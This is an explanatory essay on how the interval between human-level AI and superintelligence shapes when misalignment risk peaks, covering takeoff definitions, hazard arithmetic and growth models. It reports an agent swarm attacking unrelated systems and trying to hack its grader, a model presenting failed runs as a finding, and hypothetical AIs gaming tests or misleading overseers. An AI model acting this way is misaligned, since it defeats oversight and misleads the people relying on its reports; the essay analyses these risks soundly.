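# How the Time Between Human-Level AI and Superintelligence Affects When Misalignment Risk Peaks

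## Two stages of AI capability and the time between them

*Takeoff* is the rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capability from systems about as able as human experts to systems far more able than any human. Nobody knows how long it will take, and writers have considered everything from minutes to centuries. Its length matters for the risk of losing control of AI because it determines how much time people have to find and fix problems before the more powerful systems arrive, and how long they must live alongside capable systems they do not fully trust.

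The rise starts from *early transformative AI*, the first AI able to do most human intellectual work, including AI research, at about the level of human experts. (Holden Karnofsky's blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* uses "transformative" for AI that could have world-changing consequences.) For example, an AI company's research staff might consist of a hundred thousand copies of one such system, which propose experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. Their human manager can read only a small fraction of this work, but she can pick any one experiment, follow the reasoning and run it again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best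 human researchers working without AI.

*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same definition. A grandmaster watching a modern chess engine can see that it won, but often can't tell during the game why a move is good, and has no useful advice to give. Superintelligence would put everyone in the grandmaster's position in science, business, persuasion and war. The educational site AISafety.info points out that in chess and Go, only years passed between AI matching the best players and AI becoming so strong that human input no longer helped it.

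The *interval* is the time between early transformative AI and superintelligence, in calendar time unless another unit is named. A takeoff is fast if the interval is short and slow if it is long. *The first type of transformative AI?*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes two futures that show how much the interval could matter. In one, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces an extremely advanced and possibly rogue system. In the other, AI agents of roughly human level first spread through the economy, people learn to handle them by trial and error, and rapid self-improvement comes later.

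### Why the two stages pose different dangers

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system of about human ability is in some ways a familiar problem, since people have long had to manage capable humans who might cheat or steal. People have less experience managing large numbers of copies of one system, which share its flaws, work around the clock and can coordinate.

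In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a recent incident involving OpenAI, a rival developer, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

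The incident also shows why the first stage is partly manageable, since investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done. When systems are near human level, people can read a sample of their work, test them in staged situations and shut them down, though they will miss things, and miss more as the volume of work grows. With superintelligence, each of these checks may fail. A reviewer may not understand the work well enough to judge it, a system may recognise a test and behave well during it, and a system that can outplan its operators may be able to stop them from shutting it down.

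Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, call the two stages "Before" and "After". According to the supplementary material to their book, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction. The alignment must then hold in the second stage, when the AI could kill them if it preferred to, and nobody can safely rehearse that stage. The same commenter allows that the line between the stages can blur, because an AI with only a 10% chance of seizing power might still try if it expects more powerful AIs to come later and sees the present as its best shot. Such an attempt would probably serve as a warning, but it is still a danger of the first stage.

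The stages are also linked, because first-stage systems will probably do much of the work of building second-stage ones. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one for self-improvement would leave people in an extremely bad position. A fault in a first-stage system might then cause no visible harm until the second stage.

### Three meanings of "peak risk"

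People who ask when the risk from misaligned AI is greatest may mean different things, so the answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The peak of misalignment risk can mean the moment of highest *hazard*, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, or the stage that contributes the larger share of the total risk. A long stage with a low hazard can contribute more than a short stage with a high one. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a month throughout the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, jumps to 5% a month when superintelligence arrives, and falls to zero three months later. The probability of getting through n months at a monthly hazard of h is (1 − h)^n. If the interval lasts five years, the chance of a catastrophe during it is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. The chance that the world survives the interval and meets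 catastrophe in the next three months is 0.74 × (1 − 0.95^3), or about 11%, so more than two-thirds of the risk falls before superintelligence arrives. If the interval lasts only six months, the figures are about 3% and 14%, and most of the risk falls afterwards, although the hazard is highest after superintelligence arrives in both cases.

In the remaining sense, risk peaks at the stage when someone makes the decisive mistake, even if the harm comes later. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. He thinks this might come years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI. Suppose a company fails to notice in March that its AI researchers are misaligned, lets them design their successors over the summer,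 and loses control of a superintelligence the following year. The harm would occur in the second stage, but risk in this sense would peak in the first, because that was the last chance to prevent the harm. Knowing when that last chance occurs is more useful for deciding where to direct effort than knowing when the harm occurs.

### From Good's argument to Bostrom's three speeds

The idea of a runaway from human-level to far greater intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could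 design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought Good had correctly described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as one.

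Good's argument starts from a machine already far beyond every human, so it doesn't cover how long reaching that point might take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the path into steps. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step follows "soon after" the one before, unless a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention intervenes (he calls these "defeaters"). He conservatively defined "soon after" as within decades, but thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Since early transformative AI works at the level of human experts, the interval covers the later part of Chalmers's second step and all of his third. Because active prevention is one of the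 defeaters, the length of the interval is partly a matter of choice.

Chalmers also set out the arithmetic behind the shortest estimates. If computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers noted that physics rules out an infinite series, but the process could stop well short of infinity and still far exceed human ability.

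The vocabulary of takeoff speeds owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he sorted takeoffs by how much time they leave for a response:

| Takeoff | Time from human level to superintelligence | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, with little time to adapt |
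| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt and respond as it unfolds |

Bostrom wrote that in the fast case "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. He modelled the rate of improvement as the effort going into making a system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. He expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracts money and attention, and to rise faster still after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

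Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, did not find the argument convincing. She mainly doubted that any project would reach the crossover quickly. She calculated that if Google made its search engine 10% faster, its staff might save 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement would come only very slightly sooner. Such feedback stays small until a product does a large share of its maker's work. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. This weakens her objection considerably, but it doesn't show how fast progress will be once the feedback is strong.

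### The presumption that slower is safer

Bostrom's categories describe what each takeoff speed permits. In an early analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which speed is preferable and what to do about it. They count takeoffs of days to months as fast and takeoffs of years or decades as slow, so a two-year takeoff is slow on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's.

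Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave a few reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers working in advance do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real threat, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and might bring hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up, so several actors are likely to hold advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether this is good overall, but thought it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power and make the world less dependent on any single system behaving well.

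Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from this that people should push for a slow takeoff where they can, but aim present-day safety research at a fast one, because a fast takeoff would leave so little time for later work that each early contribution would count for more. Safety researchers had argued against "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain, because it would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied that such an opaque system might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, and that this could be a reason to prefer neuromorphic AI.

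Their multipliers were guesses, but their point about studying the real systems still looks right. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also gives time to adapt and respond as the key advantage of a slow takeoff, since people can correct their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful.

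The common view is therefore that longer intervals are safer, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted only the useful work that people could do during the interval, not what might go wrong during it. In the invented example above, the total risk is about 37% for the five-year interval and about 17% for the six-month one, because the hazards stay fixed and the world is exposed to them for longer. Even if the extra years removed all the danger from superintelligence, the five-year total would still be 26%. With those numbers, extra time lowers the total risk only if people also use it to make the first stage safer. Real hazards may be very different, and much depends on the balance between *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, and *step risk*, which the world runs once in making a transition. Time alone may also not be enough. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills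 us in a few decades* argues, with admitted uncertainty, that even in a gradual takeoff someone has to solve hard alignment problems deeply and early.

How long the interval should be has become an urgent question in late 2026. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. On that forecast, perhaps a year remains to decide.

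## How the interval is measured

Most writers, including Bostrom, give the length of takeoff in months or years. It can also be measured by how much AI research is done, how many models are trained, or how many laws are passed during it, and each measure matters for a different part of the risk. A takeoff can be long by one measure and short by another, because a month might be enough for an enormous amount of AI research but too short to train a new model or pass a law.

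If a company that has just built early transformative AI runs one million copies of it as researchers, each at the speed of a human colleague, it gets a million researcher-months of work in one month, or about 83,000 researcher-years. One million is far below the upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future that Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. However, that estimate assumes cheap models, which would probably be weaker than the company's best.

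| Unit | What the month contains | What the unit mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | One month | How long laws, institutions and human deliberation have to respond |
| Model generations | No complete training run, if a run takes 100 days | How often developers can test a model, find a fault and correct it in the next one |
| Research effort | About 83,000 researcher-years | How much alignment work gets done |

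### Calendar time and model generations

Human institutions run on calendar time, however many AI systems work alongside them. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. A company safety board that meets every week will meet about four times in a month, however much research the company's AI systems produce in that time. AI assistants could help board members read and draft faster, but a vote, a court case or a shift in public opinion would still take time.

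Hazard is also usually measured in calendar time, though the unit fits less well there because a misaligned AI gets more chances to do harm when more copies of it are working. Suppose each researcher-year of AI work carries a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a catastrophe. A million copies would then create a risk of about 0.8% a month, and ten million copies about 8%. By running more copies, the company could add a lot of state risk without lengthening the interval.

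Model generations matter because developers discover some faults only after training. They might find that a new model misreports its results when its input suggests that nobody will check them. They can change the training to prevent this, but they have to train another model to find out whether the change worked. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers training runs that initially last 30 or 100 days. The example month covers less than a third of a 100-day run, or one 30-day run with almost no time left to test the result. Even if the million researchers came up with excellent proposals for the next model, they might be unable to test them within the month.

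Developers also have quicker remedies, such as giving an existing model some extra training, blocking certain actions or adding monitoring, so the number of generations tracks only the corrections that need a new model. A higher number isn't always better, either. Each new model may have faults that the previous one lacked, and developers need time to look for them. In a ten-month interval, two generations leave five months for each model and ten generations leave one. (The time per generation also does much to determine how long the interval lasts.)

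Researchers often measure AI progress in *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. If six of those years fit into one calendar year, regulators would have one year to deal with six years of change. Safety methods that worked on January's models would also have to work on December's models, which would differ from them as much as models built six years apart do at the recent pace.

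Effective compute is therefore a rough guide to how much the newest systems differ from those people have studied. It is rough because a tenfold increase may not bring the same gain in ability each time. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is another possible measure.

### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

The 83,000 researcher-years are many times the work that the world's alignment researchers have done so far. But the total doesn't separate work that many researchers can do in parallel from steps that have to happen in sequence, so it may overstate how many problems they could solve.

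A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let e be the time a project spends waiting for experiments, s the thinking in which each step depends on the last, and p the thinking that researchers can divide among themselves. With N researchers who each think k times as fast as a human, the project takes

T = e + (s + p/N) / k

Suppose a project needs six months of waiting for experiments, 18 months of sequential thinking and 98 years of thinking that can be divided among researchers. One human would need a century. A million researchers at human speed could get through the 98 years in under an hour, but the project would still take them two years. If they thought ten times as fast, it would take about eight months. Adding researchers or speeding up their thinking further could not bring it below six months unless they found a way to run the experiments faster.

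A month of work by a million copies of an AI researcher would suit some kinds of alignment research much better than others. The copies could read millions of transcripts for signs of deception, or try thousands of variations on a test. They would find it harder to develop a new theory of how a model's goals form during training, because they might not know which question to ask until they had answered the previous one. They would also share many blind spots, so they might all make the same mistake.

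Nobody knows how much of alignment research is sequential. Research on making AI more capable also has sequential steps, which would slow the takeoff. The worst case for safety is that capability research divides easily among a million AI copies and alignment research doesn't.

### Counting alignment work instead of months

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of discussions at a 2019 Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme, proposes that takeoff no longer be measured in calendar time, because its speed doesn't always determine how much people can influence the outcome. If the first human-level AI consisted of simulated humans who were still on humanity's side, humanity would in effect be working much faster, and might stay in full control of a takeoff that lasted only a few days. A less exotic example is automation that makes every computer scientist 100 times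 as effective.

The post therefore suggests measuring takeoff by the amount of alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. It offers two rough indicators, the number of AI safety papers and humans' total economic output over the period, and expresses hope that someone will find a better one.

A commenter said that the amount of work that fits into a given period is hard to predict, because people can produce far more in a crisis than anyone expects, as they did in the Second World War. The commenter added that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and thought that this ignorance leads back to wanting more calendar time.

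The post seems right about why time is valuable, and its second example looks much less speculative now than it did in 2019. But counting papers would be a poor method once AI can write them by the thousand, especially if a misaligned AI is writing them. Also, if "slow" means that people get a lot of alignment work done, slow takeoffs are safer almost by definition. Testing whether a longer interval is safer requires a measure of length that doesn't already include the benefit. The amount of alignment work also leaves out how long the world is exposed to AI systems that might be misaligned. It is therefore better to measure the interval in calendar time and estimate separately how much useful work would fit into it.

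### Economic growth

Other researchers have tried to measure takeoff by its effect on the economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

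Christiano thinks a slow takeoff in this sense is more likely than a fast one. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will probably build it first, and he expects even that version to transform the world. His test therefore tracks whether superintelligence arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal, where people have had good reason to pay attention, but it doesn't measure the length of the interval.

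AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found few times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The clearest case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years although it had never before doubled in 4,000. There was probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would therefore be very unusual, but the estimates for the distant past are sparse, and history contains few changes as large as the arrival of AI that can do most human work.

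A takeoff can pass the test for being slow and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can fully substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI and humans produce equal amounts. If humans produce 1 unit, the total goes from 2 to about 4 over the following year as AI output goes from 1 to 3. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only 1/81 of a unit. The total roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

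Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, starts measuring earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. By this measure, most of the takeoff happens before AI can do everything people do. The measure is useful for judging how much society would already have experienced by then, but it gives a longer takeoff than measuring from early transformative AI to superintelligence. Two people can therefore quote very different takeoff lengths without disagreeing about what will happen.

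Fast economic growth can also come without a sudden jump in AI capability. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the disagreements about AI risk, separates three questions: how fast the economy grows, whether there is a sudden jump, and whether there is an intelligence explosion. By its account, the economist Robin Hanson expects neither a jump nor an explosion, but thinks the economy could come to double every few weeks or months. Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, with complete doublings of output along the way. Yudkowsky expects both, with no significant doublings before the end.

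Kokotajlo rejects economic growth as a measure because he thinks the point of no return for reducing AI risk may come before growth accelerates. Both would result from advances in AI, but they may depend on different abilities and follow with different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might willingly pay for it. To accelerate the world economy, companies would have to design new products and build factories, which takes years. The point of no return might only require a misaligned AI to convince the people in charge that its safety training had worked, which many of them would already want to believe.

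Kokotajlo also compares AI takeoff with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output had barely begun to accelerate. However, growth was already speeding up in parts of Europe, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. An observer who watched the leading countries would have had more warning than one who watched the world total. Something similar may be true of AI, because the first signs of acceleration are likely to appear inside a few companies.

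Kokotajlo's objection is convincing if the purpose is to warn people in time. He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that matter before the first possible point of no return. These include whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are worried, and whether several projects are near the front. He admits that this definition is less precise. Christiano's test is still a good way to describe how far AI has spread through the economy, but the world could fail it and still have had plenty of warning. If superintelligence arrives within the next few years, there may not be enough time for a four-year doubling of world output.

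### Where the interval begins and ends

All these measures need a start and an end, and AI capability is so uneven that neither has a clear date. By late 2026, AI had proved famous theorems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. When the model came out in September, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. His colleague Jakub Pachocki called the same model the automated research intern he had been waiting for, which is well short of an expert researcher.

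Epoch AI has tested whether such models can do its own staff's work. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who trusted the write-up.

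Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to pick out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This makes a benchmark score a poor way to date the start of the interval.

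These results don't show that AI is far from doing the work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the earlier trial because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so the remaining tasks are the ones that AI still fails. AI has improved quickly at other paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which means its work still fell short on most of the projects.

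The remaining failures are also harder to describe than they used to be. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and the model wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

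Whether the interval has begun thus depends on the definition. It has begun if Brockman is right that AGI is here, and it is close to beginning by Mollick's standard. Epoch's results suggest that current models are not quite early transformative AI, because they still have trouble choosing what to investigate and judging what they have found. The definition can also change the interval's length a great deal, even though the events and dangers stay the same. If superintelligence arrived in December 2028, an interval that started with GPT-6 Astra would last 27 months, while one that started in December 2027, when AI might first meet Epoch's standard, would last 12.

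The end of the interval is unclear as well. Superintelligence has to excel at virtually everything, so the last few skills to improve determine when it arrives. An AI could learn to deceive its operators and break into their computers long before it surpassed the best graphic designers, and some of the dangers of the second stage would begin before the interval was over. Bostrom also counts a system as a kind of superintelligence if it does what a human mind can do but much faster, or if it combines many lesser minds into a far more capable whole. By that standard, a million human-level AI researchers who work together well might already qualify.

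The AI Futures Project avoids some of this vagueness by tying its milestones to particular kinds of work. SAR concerns AI research. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. TED-AI falls short of superintelligence, so the time from SAR to TED-AI covers only part of the interval.

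## What sets the length of the interval

The length of the interval depends mostly on how much AI systems can speed up the research that improves them. Suppose a developer uses its early transformative AI for AI research, and the AI finds a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The developer can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, which doubles its research workforce. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, which enlarges the workforce again. Improvements that make each copy more capable speed up later research in much the same way.

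If this loop rapidly accelerates progress without extra hardware, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. Better chips could strengthen the loop too, but companies need years to design and manufacture them, so a short interval would depend more on software.

The AI research workforce would be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of model output a day. In one test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would supply 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ. Chan and colleagues say the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that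 expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems; if it cost ten times as much, the workforce would be ten times smaller.

In August 2026, AI systems at Anthropic did 26% of the research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems that help build their successors could keep progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They roughly estimated that this would require research output to rise by about 15% for every point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points after February 2025, and its staff reported a fourfold speed-up from using them. That is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), below the estimated 15%.

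The loop was therefore not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The staff probably overestimated their speed-up, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, the survey behind it dates from April, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

### A growth law for the loop

Economists often describe such a loop with the equation

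dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability, k sets the starting pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of capability takes the same amount of time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if p is above 1, each takes less time than the last.

The equation also gives the time T that capability needs to grow by a factor of M. Measure capability in units of its starting level, so that A begins at 1 and k equals the initial growth rate g. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/(gA^p). Adding up these times from A = 1 to A = M gives

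T = (M^(1−p) − 1) / (g(1−p))

When p is exactly 1, the formula becomes T = ln M / g.

Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of about 1.1 a year for the efficiency of AI algorithms, which means that efficiency triples every year. Nobody knows how large a gain separates early transformative AI from superintelligence, but a thousandfold gain shows how much depends on p:

| Feedback strength p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain |
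|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 months | 17 years | About 56 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 9 days | 1.8 years |

The first doubling takes between six and nine months in all three cases. Someone watching only that doubling, using today's noisy measures of capability, could hardly tell whether a thousandfold gain was two or 56 years away.

The time T also depends on the starting pace, g. If a developer replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones, g might jump. T is inversely proportional to g, so a tenfold jump would cut the 56 years to 5.6. The interval can therefore last only a few years even when the feedback is too weak to make progress accelerate.

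### Progress comes in rounds

With p at 1.5, capability in the equation reaches infinity about three weeks after the thousandfold mark. Almost everyone who uses such equations expects them to stop fitting before then, and the important question is when.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while in practice it comes in rounds. A developer trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the developer trains the successor. The time for one round is the *generation time*. If generation time has a minimum, say a month, then only finitely many rounds fit before any future date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

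Capability can still become enormous. If every round takes six months and adds the square of the current capability, then capability that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within two years.

Ord proves a theorem about when growth in rounds reaches infinity in finite time. Two conditions must both hold. The rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains per round must not shrink so quickly that their total stays finite. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so even huge gains in each round will not produce infinite capability by any date.

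In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. Each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers later used the same series.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. After four years, computing speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. It then rises 16-fold every year, reaching 512 times its original level after five years and more than 8,000 times after six.

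Ord thinks rounds of improvement very likely have some minimum length. Some rounds already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will first speed up as AI systems shorten the rounds, then settle at a fast exponential pace when the rounds can't get shorter, and then level off as capability nears some limit.

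Seen this way, the length of the interval is the number of rounds it takes to reach superintelligence multiplied by their average length. Ten rounds would take more than three years at four months each, or ten months at one month each. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, which would help outsiders estimate the interval's length.

### Diminishing returns

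Progress accelerates only if the growing AI workforce can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ideas get harder to find because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. The literature on AI, including Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describes this balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

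It is easy to confuse r with the exponent p in the growth law, especially because Ord writes that exponent as r. They are different quantities that share the threshold of 1. Economists use λ for how strongly the pace of progress responds to more researchers, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, and the workforce grows in proportion to A,

r = λ/β and p = 1 + λ − β

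Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but progress can occur at very different speeds for the same r. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, then r and p are both 1.4, and the thousandfold gain takes about 2.1 years at the same initial growth rate as before. If λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.4 but p is only 1.08, and the gain takes about 4.8 years. An estimate of r can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how long the interval would be.

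Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a first doubling of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace due to software alone. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays at its estimated level and that nothing else slows progress.

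The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values well below 1. The interval for the third, language models, runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so it only just excludes a slowdown. Another group estimated r at 0.83 from computer chess.

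The historical figures may be too high. Developers were rapidly adding computing power during the same years, so some apparent progress in software may have depended on the extra hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and they may miss the effect of AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which could make them too low. In my reading, the evidence leans only slightly towards acceleration.

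### Computing power and data

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. New algorithms then make everything ten times as efficient. Each experiment now needs a tenth of the computing power, but the next model is effectively ten times larger, so the experiments have to be ten times larger too. The developer can still run only 100, even if it has millions of AI researchers.

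Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and better AI researchers might learn more from each experiment. Computing power clearly matters a lot to developers now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

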